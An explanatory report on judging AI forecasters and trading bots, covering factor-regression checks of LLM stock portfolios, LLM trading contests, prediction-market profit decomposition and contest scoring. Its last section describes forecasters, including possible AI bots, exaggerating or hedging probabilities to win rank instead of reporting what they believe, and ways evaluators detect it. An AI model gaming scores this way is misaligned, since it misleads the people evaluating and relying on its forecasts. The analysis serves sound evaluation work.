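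The published figures allow a rough test of alpha. Removing the market's share of the volatility leaves √(14.5² − (0.51 × 13.3)²) = 12.8% a year. The t-statistic is therefore about 0.86, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.39. At the same rate, reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take 5.5 years, and reaching 3 would take more than 12. We would expect the best of three portfolios with no true alpha and independent results to do about this well over a year.

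The record also changed quickly. In May, FutureSearch reported an annualized alpha of 21% and a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 for the same portfolio. If the May figure covers nine months, the portfolio had gained about 16 percentage points more than its market exposure explained. By August, that lead was about 11 points, so it must have shrunk by roughly 5 points over the summer, even though the forecasts had not changed.

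FutureSearch reports only its exposure to the market, although its method makes other exposures likely. In each industry, it bought the stock that looked cheapest relative to FutureSearch's own valuation and shorted the bottom half, making 51 purchases and 231 short positions. The purchases with the largest estimated upside include Albemarle, Centene and Moderna, each worth less than $13 billion at the time, which is small for the S&P 500. Some of the 10.9% could therefore be the return on small or cheap stocks. If such stocks did badly that year, however, the true alpha would be higher.

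Anyone with the portfolio's daily returns could use a four-factor regression to check how much of its performance came from market and factor exposure. A second check is to rebuild the portfolio with a simple rule, such as buying the stock in each industry with the lowest price relative to last year's earnings and shorting the most expensive half. If the rule does as well, the AI's research added nothing that year. Fu likewise recommends comparing language-model signals with factor models and trend-following rules.

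The results also leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing the shorted stocks. A real investor would receive dividends on the 51 stocks held long and pay them on the 231 sold short, so the net effect of dividends depends on the yields of the two groups.

### Trading contests between language models

In Alpha Arena, the research lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency with real money. The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money, and GPT-5 finished last.

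The standings list balances but not exposures, so they can't show whether Qwen forecast prices well or just held large positions in coins that rose. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* adds that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the others did, while Claude rarely did. All four lost heavily, so the direction of their bets alone doesn't explain the results. An evaluator would need each account's positions over time, including any leverage, meaning positions larger than the account's own money. With fourfold leverage, for example, an account gains about 22% when its coins rise by 5.5%.

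Each model also traded only one account over one short period. The organizers' *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* acknowledges limited samples, a short evaluation and bias from the prompt, and warns against using a single run to name a permanent winner.

A larger live test ran 21 language models for 50 days with simulated portfolios of American stocks and Polymarket positions. The models had distinct styles that reflected how much risk they took, which is a reason to measure exposures before comparing returns. The period was also short for so many entrants. If the part of each stock portfolio's return not explained by its exposures had an annual volatility of 10%, its standard error over 50 trading days would be 4.5 percentage points. Assuming independent results, the best of 21 models with no stock-picking skill would be expected to earn about 8 percentage points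 more than its exposures explained.

A live contest can run each trading day only once. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, instead ran backtests on a rally, a bear market and a crash in American markets. The models received each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang ran each period with and without company names to see whether the models were relying on memory.

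Across 91 runs of six models, no alpha was significant. Market and style exposures accounted for a median of 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with random choices from the same sector on the same day, and the models did no better. This comparison removes the sector's return without a regression.

Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the results follow a bell curve, a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between two models would therefore require about 13 runs of each. Averaging those runs would reduce the effect of randomness within the models, but not the effect of luck in the market period they all share.

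Exposures also matter in a backtest on Chinese stocks from the start of 2024 to April 2026. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 Plus's portfolio gained 85.3% and Kimi's lost 24.2%, while the CSI 300 index gained 36.9%. The researchers had removed identifying information from the stocks so that the models couldn't rely on remembered prices.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) measured the style of portfolios from the stocks they held. On average, the language models' holdings were 0.40 standard deviations above the typical stock in momentum and 0.23 above it in volatility. Portfolios run by conventional machine-learning programs had similar momentum but were 0.66 standard deviations below the typical stock in volatility. Volatile stocks with strong momentum often do well in a rising market, so an 85% gain is weak evidence of stock-picking skill until someone subtracts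 the return on those styles. These figures are averages for each type of program, and Qwen's exposures may have differed.

### What the regression can miss

A factor model removes only the returns of factors it includes. Chen and Pu's top 20 leaned heavily toward companies that benefit from spending on AI. Most of these companies are growth stocks, so the value factor captures part of this tilt, but they can also rise together when growth stocks in general do not. An evaluator could add a factor for AI stocks, measured as the return of a fixed basket of them minus the market's return.

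For that to be fair, the basket should come from a list that existed in April 2025. Otherwise, someone can always look back, find the group of stocks that did best and use it to explain away the alpha. Even with a basket chosen in advance, a system that favored AI stocks before they rose may have made a good forecast. But it was one forecast about one industry, so the evaluator should count it as one large bet instead of hundreds of daily successes.

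A portfolio's exposures can also change over time, while the regression estimates only their average. In an invented example, a portfolio has a beta of 1.5 for six months while the market gains 20%, then a beta of 0.5 for six months while the market loses 10%. It earns 30% and then loses 5%, for a total of 25% without compounding. With an average beta of 1, the market appears to explain 10 percentage points of that return, which leaves an alpha of 15 points. All of that alpha came from one well-timed cut in market exposure rather than from stock picking, and a single correct guess is weak evidence of skill.

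*From Knowing to Doing* calculated exposures from each day's holdings, which shows such changes directly. This is especially useful for a portfolio like Chen and Pu's, which replaced more than half of its stocks daily. Neither method reveals the risk of a rare large loss that has not happened yet. A later section covers that risk.

Leverage makes it hard to compare alphas between portfolios. Doubling every position in FutureSearch's portfolio would have raised its alpha from 10.9% to about 22%, before borrowing costs, but it would also have doubled the noise and left the t-statistic at 0.86. Dividing alpha by the volatility of the noise gives a ratio of about 0.85, which doesn't depend on leverage.

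People also disagree about which benchmark is fair. FutureSearch's lead of 4 percentage points over the S&P 500 and its alpha of 10.9% measure different things. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* argues that requiring a long-short portfolio to earn more than stocks is too strict, because stocks beat cash most of the time and such a portfolio often carries less market risk. It argues that an investor who already holds the market should look at whether the portfolio has alpha.

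By that standard, a portfolio can be worth owning although it returns less than the index. If FutureSearch's alpha were real and free of costs, the best mix of its portfolio and an index fund would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.73, compared with 1.51 for the index alone. But an investor choosing only one of the two would care about total return and risk, and on those measures they were nearly equal.

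### Alpha and the quality of probabilities

A reliable alpha would show that a system's picks reflected information about future returns that was not already in the price, but not that its probabilities were accurate. Suppose two systems pick the same stocks, each with a true 55% chance of beating its industry (invented numbers). One system gives each stock a 55% chance and the other gives it 90%. If both invest the same amount in each stock, they have the same alpha, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.37, which is much worse than answering 50% every time.

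FutureSearch's forecasts valued Ford at 275% more than its market price, but its portfolio shorted Ford because General Motors ranked higher in the same industry. The short position could therefore make money even if Ford's price stayed far below that valuation. The portfolio tests how well the system ranks companies within an industry, but it is only a weak test of whether its valuations are right.

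The underlying forecasts will also take years to settle. FutureSearch values each company by forecasting its revenue, profit margin and payments to shareholders five and ten years ahead. The share price may rise within a year because investors come to agree with those forecasts, or for an unrelated reason such as a takeover bid.

A low alpha doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. A system that exactly matches the market's information has an alpha of zero before costs, but its estimates could still be valuable to someone who needs a forecast where no market exists. For that person, FutureSearch's Brier scores and tournament results are more relevant than its stock returns.

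To test how well a stock-picking system estimates probabilities, a developer can ask it for the chance that each stock will beat its industry over the next three months. An evaluator can compare the system's Brier score with that of a constant 50% forecast or a simple model based on known factors. The S&P 500 would provide nearly 500 questions a quarter, but their outcomes would be correlated, so the evaluator should group them by quarter when estimating the standard error.

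## Finding where prediction-market profits come from

Some simple trading rules, such as selling unlikely outcomes or quoting both buy and sell prices, can make money in prediction markets without a forecast. A bot's profit may come from one of these rules, from other traders' mistakes or from private information. Before comparing the bot with such rules, an evaluator can split its profit on each trade into the part gained by choosing the right side and the part gained from the price at which it traded.

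### Direction and execution

For a contract bought and held to settlement, the profit is

outcome − entry price = (outcome − reference price) + (reference price − entry price),

where the outcome is $1 or $0. The first bracket measures direction and the second measures execution.

Suppose two traders buy Yes on the same contract, one at 50 cents and the other at 85 cents, and both are right. The first makes 50 cents and the second makes 15. The table splits their profits in four ways, using an invented average price and invented midpoints between the best buying and selling prices.

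| Reference price | Early buyer: direction + execution | Late buyer: direction + execution |
|---|---|---|
| Early price, 50¢ | 50 + 0 | 50 − 35 |
| Average price over the contract's life, 70¢ | 30 + 20 | 30 − 15 |
| Late price, 85¢ | 15 + 35 | 15 + 0 |
| Midpoint at each purchase, 49¢ and 84¢ | 51 − 1 | 16 − 1 |

Using any single reference price can count forecasting skill as execution. Both traders get the same credit for direction, and the early buyer's whole advantage counts as execution, even though that buyer may have paid 50 cents because they correctly thought the event was much more likely than that. Using the midpoint at the time of each purchase avoids this problem by comparing the trader with the market's estimate at that moment. Execution then covers only the cost of crossing the spread or the profit from earning it.

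Even when execution is measured against the midpoint, the execution gain alone can make a market maker look more profitable than it is. Someone who buys at 48 cents when the midpoint is 50 gains 2 cents on execution. If the seller had better information and the contract is really worth 45 cents, the direction part averages −5 cents and the trade loses 3 cents on average. The evaluator should therefore always report both parts.

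### Who makes money

Joshua Della Vedova split 222 million Polymarket trades this way in a 2026 working paper. According to the abstract, reprinted in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Among human traders, direction and execution were almost unrelated, sharing less than 1% of their variance.

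The hit rates look paradoxical partly because they leave out the price paid for each contract. A trader who pays an average of 55 cents and wins 51.3% of the time loses an average of 3.7 cents per contract. On average, the bots bought more than eight days before settlement, while casual traders bought about three days before. Quantpedia attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this timing and the rest to earning the spread and placing orders better.

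Della Vedova concludes in the paper's title that profits come from "Execution, not Information", but this depends on counting early buying as execution. If each purchase were compared with the midpoint at the time, some of the 70% could turn out to be better forecasting. Della Vedova also reports that no type of trader was right more often than prices implied, which suggests that better forecasting wasn't the source. But traders who hold equal-sized positions to settlement can profit only if they win more often than the prices they paid imply. The bots' profits must therefore have come from paying less than the benchmark price, which is clearly execution, or from betting more on their better trades or selling before settlement, which may not be.

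In Della Vedova's results, using the volume-weighted average price as the reference price created a spurious negative correlation between direction and execution. This can happen because the reference price enters the two components with opposite signs, so any error in it raises one and lowers the other.

The label "automated" is also loose. According to LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution*, the paper classifies any account with more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total as a bot, which would include a busy person. Traders who lose their money early are less likely to reach 1,000 trades, so the category may over-represent accounts that had already done well.

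The same caution applies to Kalshi. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups traders in its election markets by number of trades. Those who made one trade lost 55.9% of the money they traded, those who made 2 to 100 lost nearly 10%, and those who made more than 5,000 gained 1.5%. The last group was 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of volume. The study infers that the most active traders were the most accurate, but they could also have gained 1.5% by earning a spread of a cent or two.

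*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price, while unsuccessful traders accepted prices that others had posted. But posting orders doesn't guarantee a profit. The biggest losers also act as market makers, according to three of the researchers in an interview summarized in Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026).

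Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance was modestly persistent, but warned that this might reflect sample selection instead of skill. This could happen if a study includes only accounts with enough trades in each of two months. The sample would then keep a reckless trader who wins in both months but drop one who wins in the first and goes broke early in the second, making performance look more persistent than it is.

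These findings seem to conflict with the sign-randomization study described earlier, which found a persistently skilled minority. Differences in the tests explain part of the conflict. That study drew its second set of events from the same months, while Akey and colleagues compared one month with another. Its "skilled" label also covers any recurring profit, including profit from buying early or at favorable prices. And Della Vedova's averages cover 73,935 "bots", so they could hide a few hundred good forecasters. All three studies could be right if a small group makes recurring profits and only some of its members forecast better than the market.

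### The favorite-longshot bias

A trader can also profit from other people's tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, measured this bias on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated each purchase's return if held to settlement, excluding fees, and averaged the returns in three ways.

| Weighting | Purchases below 10¢ | Purchases at 90¢ or more |
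|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event equally | +4.1% | Positive |

The return on longshots changes sign depending on whether it is averaged across contracts or events, because events with many contracts tended to have longshots with lower returns. In a hypothetical example, half of all events have one longshot each, which returns 30% on average, and the other half have nine each, which lose 10% on average. The average return is −6% across contracts but +10% across events. The dollar-weighted loss of 19.3% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

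The bias appeared in cryptocurrency and politics but not in sports, where longshots made money under both the dollar and contract weightings. It wasn't limited to beginners or to people who accepted posted prices. Accounts with the strongest habit of buying favorites earned less than other buyers of favorites, so regularly buying favorites did not guarantee the strategy's average return.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a clear bias in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Cheap contracts won far too rarely for buyers to break even after fees, while expensive ones made small profits. Its conclusion is firmer than Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's, though the two teams studied different exchanges and the Kalshi result includes fees.

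This bias overlaps with Kalshi traders' excessive betting on Yes, described earlier, because Yes is usually the cheap side in markets that mostly settle No. Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara find that the money lost on Yes helps cover market makers' losses to better-informed traders. Comparing Yes contracts at 5 cents with No contracts at 5 cents would help separate the two patterns. If only the Yes contracts lose money, the problem is a preference for Yes rather than for longshots.

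A bot could exploit either pattern, but the profit is small. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 19.3% on average, the contracts are worth about 4 cents. A trader who takes the other side at 95 cents therefore makes about 1 cent on average before fees, and only if someone will buy at 5 cents. Kalshi's fee would take a third of that, by the formula given earlier.

### Inside information and the timing of events

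Some traders already know the answer. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir studied two years of Polymarket trading, ending in February 2026, and flagged over 210,000 bets as suspicious. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts puts these bets' win rate at nearly 70% and their total profit at $143 million. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the prices of the bets and how the researchers chose them. If the researchers flagged bets partly for being profitable, that would account for some of the high win rate.

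*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes a trader who made over $1 million by predicting Google's Year in Search rankings, and another who bought contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. Dubach (2026), in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, says that the Google trader, a suspected insider, won 22 of 23 bets and turned $3 million into $4.15 million in under a day.

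If each bet were a fair coin flip, the chance of winning at least 22 of 23 would be about 1 in 350,000. But a gain of 38% implies that most of the money was bet on likely outcomes. If all the bets were the same size and price, that price was about 69 cents, and the chance of doing this well at fair prices rises to about 1 in 430. The real chance could be higher still, because several of the bets were on the same set of rankings and their outcomes were related. Statistics alone can't show that this trader was an insider.

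The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time. This is weaker evidence of leaks than it seems, because one event can settle many contracts. A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would happen by various dates. The strike settled 18 of them as Yes, including ten priced at 50 cents or less.

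Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, use such sets of deadlines to split profits into a part from predicting whether an event happens and a part from predicting when. On February 21, a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents and a strike by December 31, the latest deadline, cost 75 cents. If a strike came at all, the market therefore gave it a 20/75 = 27% chance of coming by February 28. Someone who bought the 20-cent contract made 80 cents:

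- Whether: 0.27 × ($1 − $0.75) = about 7 cents.
- When: $1 − $0.27 = about 73 cents.

Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts earned about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike, mostly from the contract with a February 28 deadline. A forecaster who was sure only that a strike would happen that year had little reason to buy that contract.

Timing profits don't prove that a trader had inside information, because anyone who sells a contract with a near deadline also makes a timing profit if the event happens after that deadline. Across 338 sets of deadlines for geopolitical events, Fan and colleagues estimated that 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts active in at least five sets had real skill at timing and almost none at predicting whether events would happen. Of the accounts selected as skilled on the earlier half of the sets, 22.5% had significant timing profits on the later half,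 compared with 9.0% of the others. But given current prices, the selected accounts' trades did not help predict whether an event would happen within three days. Among accounts active in at least ten sets, those with significant timing profits had posted the orders themselves for 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for the rest, so some of the profit may have come from offering good prices. Fan and colleagues used a sign-randomization test, which can mistake buyers of favorites for skilled traders.

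Akey and colleagues concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits. Mitts and Ofir's total is compatible with that conclusion, since it averages about $680 per suspicious bet.

An insider's probabilities are more accurate than the market's, but only on questions that the inside information covers. An AI system could gain the same advantage if its operator gave it a client's confidential documents. The evaluator can check the system's saved inputs for such material. The evaluator can also separate questions whose answers someone already knew at the time of the forecast, such as an unpublished ranking, from questions that nobody could yet answer, such as the result of a match. If the system beats the market only on the first kind, private information is a possible explanation.

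### Comparing a bot with mechanical strategies

An evaluator could adapt the factor regression used for stocks by replacing the stock factors with trading rules that need no judgment about events. The design below is a proposal.

| Benchmark | Rule | Profit it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Longshot selling | Buy No wherever Yes costs 10 cents or less, with equal money in each event, and hold to settlement | Favorite-longshot bias |
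| Quoting | Offer to buy 1 cent below the midpoint and sell 1 cent above it, with a limit on the position | Bid-ask spread |
| Early trading | Return from buying the favorite on a contract's first day, minus the return from buying it three days before the scheduled close | Early entry |

The evaluator would simulate each rule on the markets the bot could have traded, with the same fees, and then estimate

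bot's return = alpha + a × longshot selling + b × quoting + c × early trading + noise.

As an invented example, suppose that in one quarter the rules returned 2%, 3% and 1%, the bot's exposures to them were 1.5, 1 and 1, and the bot returned 9%. The rules account for (1.5 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 7 percentage points, which leaves an alpha of 2 points. The early-trading benchmark subtracts only what someone could earn by buying every favorite early, so if the bot traded early because it forecast well, the benchmark would not remove that skill.

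The list should also include any other rule that might explain the bot's trades. One such rule is arbitrage, which means buying every outcome when their combined price is less than the $1 that the winning outcome pays. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* reports on a study that estimated arbitrage profits on Polymarket at $40 million in a year. The evaluator should finalize the list and the rules before seeing the bot's results.

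*PredictionMarketBench* comes close to this design by running rule-based strategies and language-model agents on the same recorded markets. One rule, which trades when the price moves unusually far from its recent average, made money overall, but mostly in a single volatile Bitcoin episode. Because a rule-based benchmark can also be lucky, the evaluator needs its returns over many events.

Longshot selling is especially hard to assess with a regression because it earns small, steady gains until an unlikely event happens, and a short record may contain no such event. A safer method is to compare each of the bot's purchases with past purchases at the same price, in the same category and with the same time left to settlement. Suppose a bot buys at 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, while similar contracts win 96% of the time (invented numbers). The bot makes an average of 2 cents per contract,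 but anyone buying similar contracts at that price would have made 1 cent. Detecting the other cent with 80% power takes about 2,300 independent contracts, even if the 96% is known exactly.

Quoting is hard to simulate because a recorded trade at 48 cents doesn't show that another order at that price would also have filled. The developer can test the forecasts' contribution more directly by keeping the bot's trading program and randomly swapping its forecasts between contracts with similar prices, spreads and closing dates. If most of the profit remains, the forecasts contributed little. If it disappears, they mattered, though the bot may have based them on private information or a fast news feed.

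### Prophet Arena

Better probabilities don't guarantee a profit either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives language models search results and current prices for events on Kalshi, then scores their accuracy and simulated returns. The first results covered 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. The return is the average amount paid back per dollar bet, so 1 is break-even. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

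| Forecaster | Brier score | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

GPT-5 scored slightly better than the market, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and a model that sees the price can nearly match the market's score by copying the price. GPT-5 still lost about 6 cents per dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 had a worse Brier score than Grok 4 and a higher return, but its return is too imprecise to rank the two.

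A return above the market's 0.899 doesn't show that a model could trade well. The simulation bets $1 on whichever side is better value according to the forecast. When the forecast is the market price itself, both sides look equally good, and the rule as stated breaks ties by buying Yes. The market baseline would therefore buy Yes every time, which is a poor strategy when traders overpay for Yes.

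### How accuracy and profit can part

Betting the same amount on every contract can turn good forecasts into losses. Suppose a forecaster faces two contracts (all numbers are invented).

| | Market price | Forecast | True chance | Expected profit on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | +$0.40 |
| Contract 2 | 5% | 8% | 2% | −$0.60 |

The forecaster's expected Brier score is better than the market's by 0.019 on average, because the correction on the first contract is much larger than the error on the second. Yet the two bets lose 20 cents in total, because a dollar buys twenty of the 5-cent contracts and a small error in probability therefore causes a large loss.

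Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that a different way of setting stakes links profit to accuracy. For a yes/no contract with price q, forecast p and outcome o, their rule for the Brier score amounts to buying 2(p − q) contracts, or buying No if the number is negative. Then

profit = 2(p − q)(o − q) = [(o − q)² − (o − p)²] + (p − q)².

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's improvement on the market's Brier score. The last term, which the paper calls divergence, can't be negative. Anyone who beats the market's average Brier score therefore makes a profit under this rule, before fees, spreads and the effect of the orders on the price. In the two-contract example, the rule turns the expected loss of 20 cents into a gain of about 8 cents, with much less money at stake.

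The formula also shows how a forecaster less accurate than the market can profit. If the market price is 50% and the true probability is 60%, a forecast of 90% is much too high but on the right side of the price. Its expected Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's. Subtracting that from the divergence of 0.16 leaves an expected profit of 8 cents.

Gu and colleagues applied the rule to forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket, using recorded buying and selling prices. One of the researchers works at Kalshi's research arm. They highlight five versions and use letters to mark different prompts.

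| Model | Return | From the score difference | From divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +38.9% | +11.7 | +27.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | +12.3 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | +16.8% | −15.4 | +32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | +7.3% | −15.6 | +22.9 |

All the returns except the last are significantly above zero. Divergence from the market price isn't a separate source of profit. If the price is exactly right, any departure from it worsens the expected score by the same amount as the divergence, so the expected profit is zero.

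GPT-5.5 (B)'s forecasts therefore contained useful information even though they were worse than the market's. By the same formula, moving about a quarter of the way from the market price toward the model's forecast would have scored slightly better than the market. The best weight is known only in hindsight, so it would need testing on new questions. A buyer of probabilities could lose accuracy by using this model's forecasts directly but might gain some by blending them with the price.

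These returns are much better than Prophet Arena's first results, but the stakes changed along with the models. With identical forecasts from Claude Fable 5, staking by the Brier rule returned 33.6 percentage points more than a rule that bet less on larger disagreements. Most of the 18 models lost money. The best result is about 6.5 standard errors above zero, so selection is unlikely to explain it. A more serious concern is that the trades may not have been possible, because the simulation assumes that orders of any size fill at the recorded price. The ForecastGym simulation, which used evidence saved in advance and different stakes, lost money.

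Gu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. If prices were fair, the chance of growth this large would be at most 55%, by the limit described earlier. The true chance could be well below that, but a record of 129 markets in which those six trades account for about 70% of the profit is too short to show that the forecasts beat the market. The trial does show that the staking rule can run with real fees and order books, at least with a few hundred dollars.

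## Recognising exploitation of scoring and contest rules

A forecaster can also get a good score or rank without giving good probabilities, by exploiting the rules of the contest. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally when someone tries to improve a benchmark score. For example, a developer who keeps whichever version ranks highest may end up with an overconfident one. Most documented cases involve human forecasters, and the evidence for AI forecasters is often only theoretical.

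### Prizes for rank

Suppose a contest has 20 entrants and ten questions, and each question has a true chance of 50%. One bot reports 70% or 30% at random on each question, and every other entrant always reports 50%. The bot's Brier score on a question is 0.09 if it guessed the right direction and 0.49 if it didn't, so its expected score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 everyone else gets. But it finishes alone in first place if at least seven guesses are right, which happens 17% of the time. If all 20 entrants had reported 50% and the organizer had drawn lots, each would have had a 5% chance of the prize.

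Adding questions reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. With 100 questions, the bot needs 61 correct guesses and has a 1.8% chance of getting them. That is still about five times an equal 1-in-274 share of the prize in a field the size of Metaculus' summer 2026 contest.

When the bot wins the ten-question contest, it looks well calibrated or even too cautious, because at least seven of the ten outcomes it favored at 70% have happened. Its results in other contests would show that only half of the outcomes it favors happen. An evaluator can also rerun the bot several times on the same saved inputs to see whether it switches between 70% and 30%. Bots that don't gamble also vary between runs, so the evaluator should look in the code for a step that exaggerates the forecasts.

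Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance, and a rival thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so by their own estimate they have a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% would raise that to 80%, because they would then win if the event happens.

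*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that if the number of entrants exceeds one divided by the probability of the least likely set of outcomes, everyone answers 0 or 100% to every question in any stable pattern of fixed strategies. Between them, the entrants submit every possible set of answers, so the winner is merely lucky. For ten independent even-odds questions, the result requires more than 1,024 entrants. For the roughly 300 questions in a Metaculus season, the number is astronomically large, so the theorem doesn't describe current bot tournaments.

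Entrants far ahead have the opposite incentive, to move their forecasts toward the field. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that the best forecaster can gain by doing this, however many questions there are. Suppose one entrant knows that each of ten events has a 90% chance, while all the others say 50%. If the informed entrant reports 90%, they finish alone in first place 93% of the time. Reporting 70% worsens their expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13 but raises their chance of winning to 99%. With 100 questions, either report would almost certainly win, so moving toward the field would make little practical difference.

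MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, admits to doing this in his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup contest. He was leading with a few matches left, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than he believed. They turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers', which his closest rival had been submitting throughout. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the first match. This would stop entrants from reacting to the standings, but it wouldn't stop the bot in the ten-question example, whose strategy doesn't depend on them.

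Winners of other contests have described deliberate gambles. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball games by modeling both the games and his rivals' likely entries. He then searched for the submission with "the highest chance of finishing with a prize". According to an excerpt in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that his honest forecast had a 15% chance of finishing in the top five and that his optimized pair of entries had a 25% chance. Part of that gain came from having two entries. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who also structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning.

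Nobody appears to have documented a bot gambling for rank in an AI tournament. The closest evidence concerns extremizing, in which a program pushes a bot's probabilities toward 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found that bots that did this in spring 2026 tended to have lower average scores (a correlation of −0.30), but the result wasn't significant after correction for the 33 features tested. Either a gamble for rank or a failed attempt to improve calibration would lower the average score, so the correlation can't distinguish between them. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, one developer who tried such adjustments and dropped them describes them as attempts at calibration, while another says only that extremizing seemed unhelpful or problematic.

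### Betting on one shared cause

Gambling works even better when many questions depend on the same event. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin determines whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and a third says 50%, which is correct given what anyone knows. The gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly has an expected log score of −0.64 per flip, the other gambler −0.87, and the honest forecaster −0.69. Over many flips, one of the gamblers almost always wins, so adding questions that depend on the same coin doesn't help the honest forecaster.

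In a real tournament, the hidden coin might be an election. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning, and a policy has an 80% chance of passing if the first side wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster gives the policy a 45% chance, while one gambling that the first side will win gives it 80%. An evaluator can detect the gamble by asking the bot for each side's chance of winning and the policy's chance in each case, then checking whether these answers combine to give its original forecast.

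A failed check may only mean that the bot handles "if" questions badly. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The better test is to score the bot over several periods with different forecast dates, so that each election affects only one period. Paleka and colleagues recommend this but say it is unclear whether current models make such bets, because the models' answers aren't very consistent.

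### What a truthful contest would cost

The simplest rule change is to pay in proportion to the score. MacKay notes that a bonus for passing a threshold or finishing first rewards misreporting, even if the underlying score is proper. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, by Kilgour and Gerchak, proposes paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. This keeps honest reporting optimal while still rewarding better forecasters. But these payments sum to zero, so forecasters with below-average scores have to pay unless the organizer adds money.

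If there is only one prize, honesty requires a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their alternative gives each of n entrants a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Every improvement in the expected score raises the chance of winning by a proportional amount, so exaggerating can't help. But even a perfect forecaster facing rivals who are always completely wrong has a chance of only 2/n. A second version holds a lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Given enough independent questions, it almost always selects the best forecaster.

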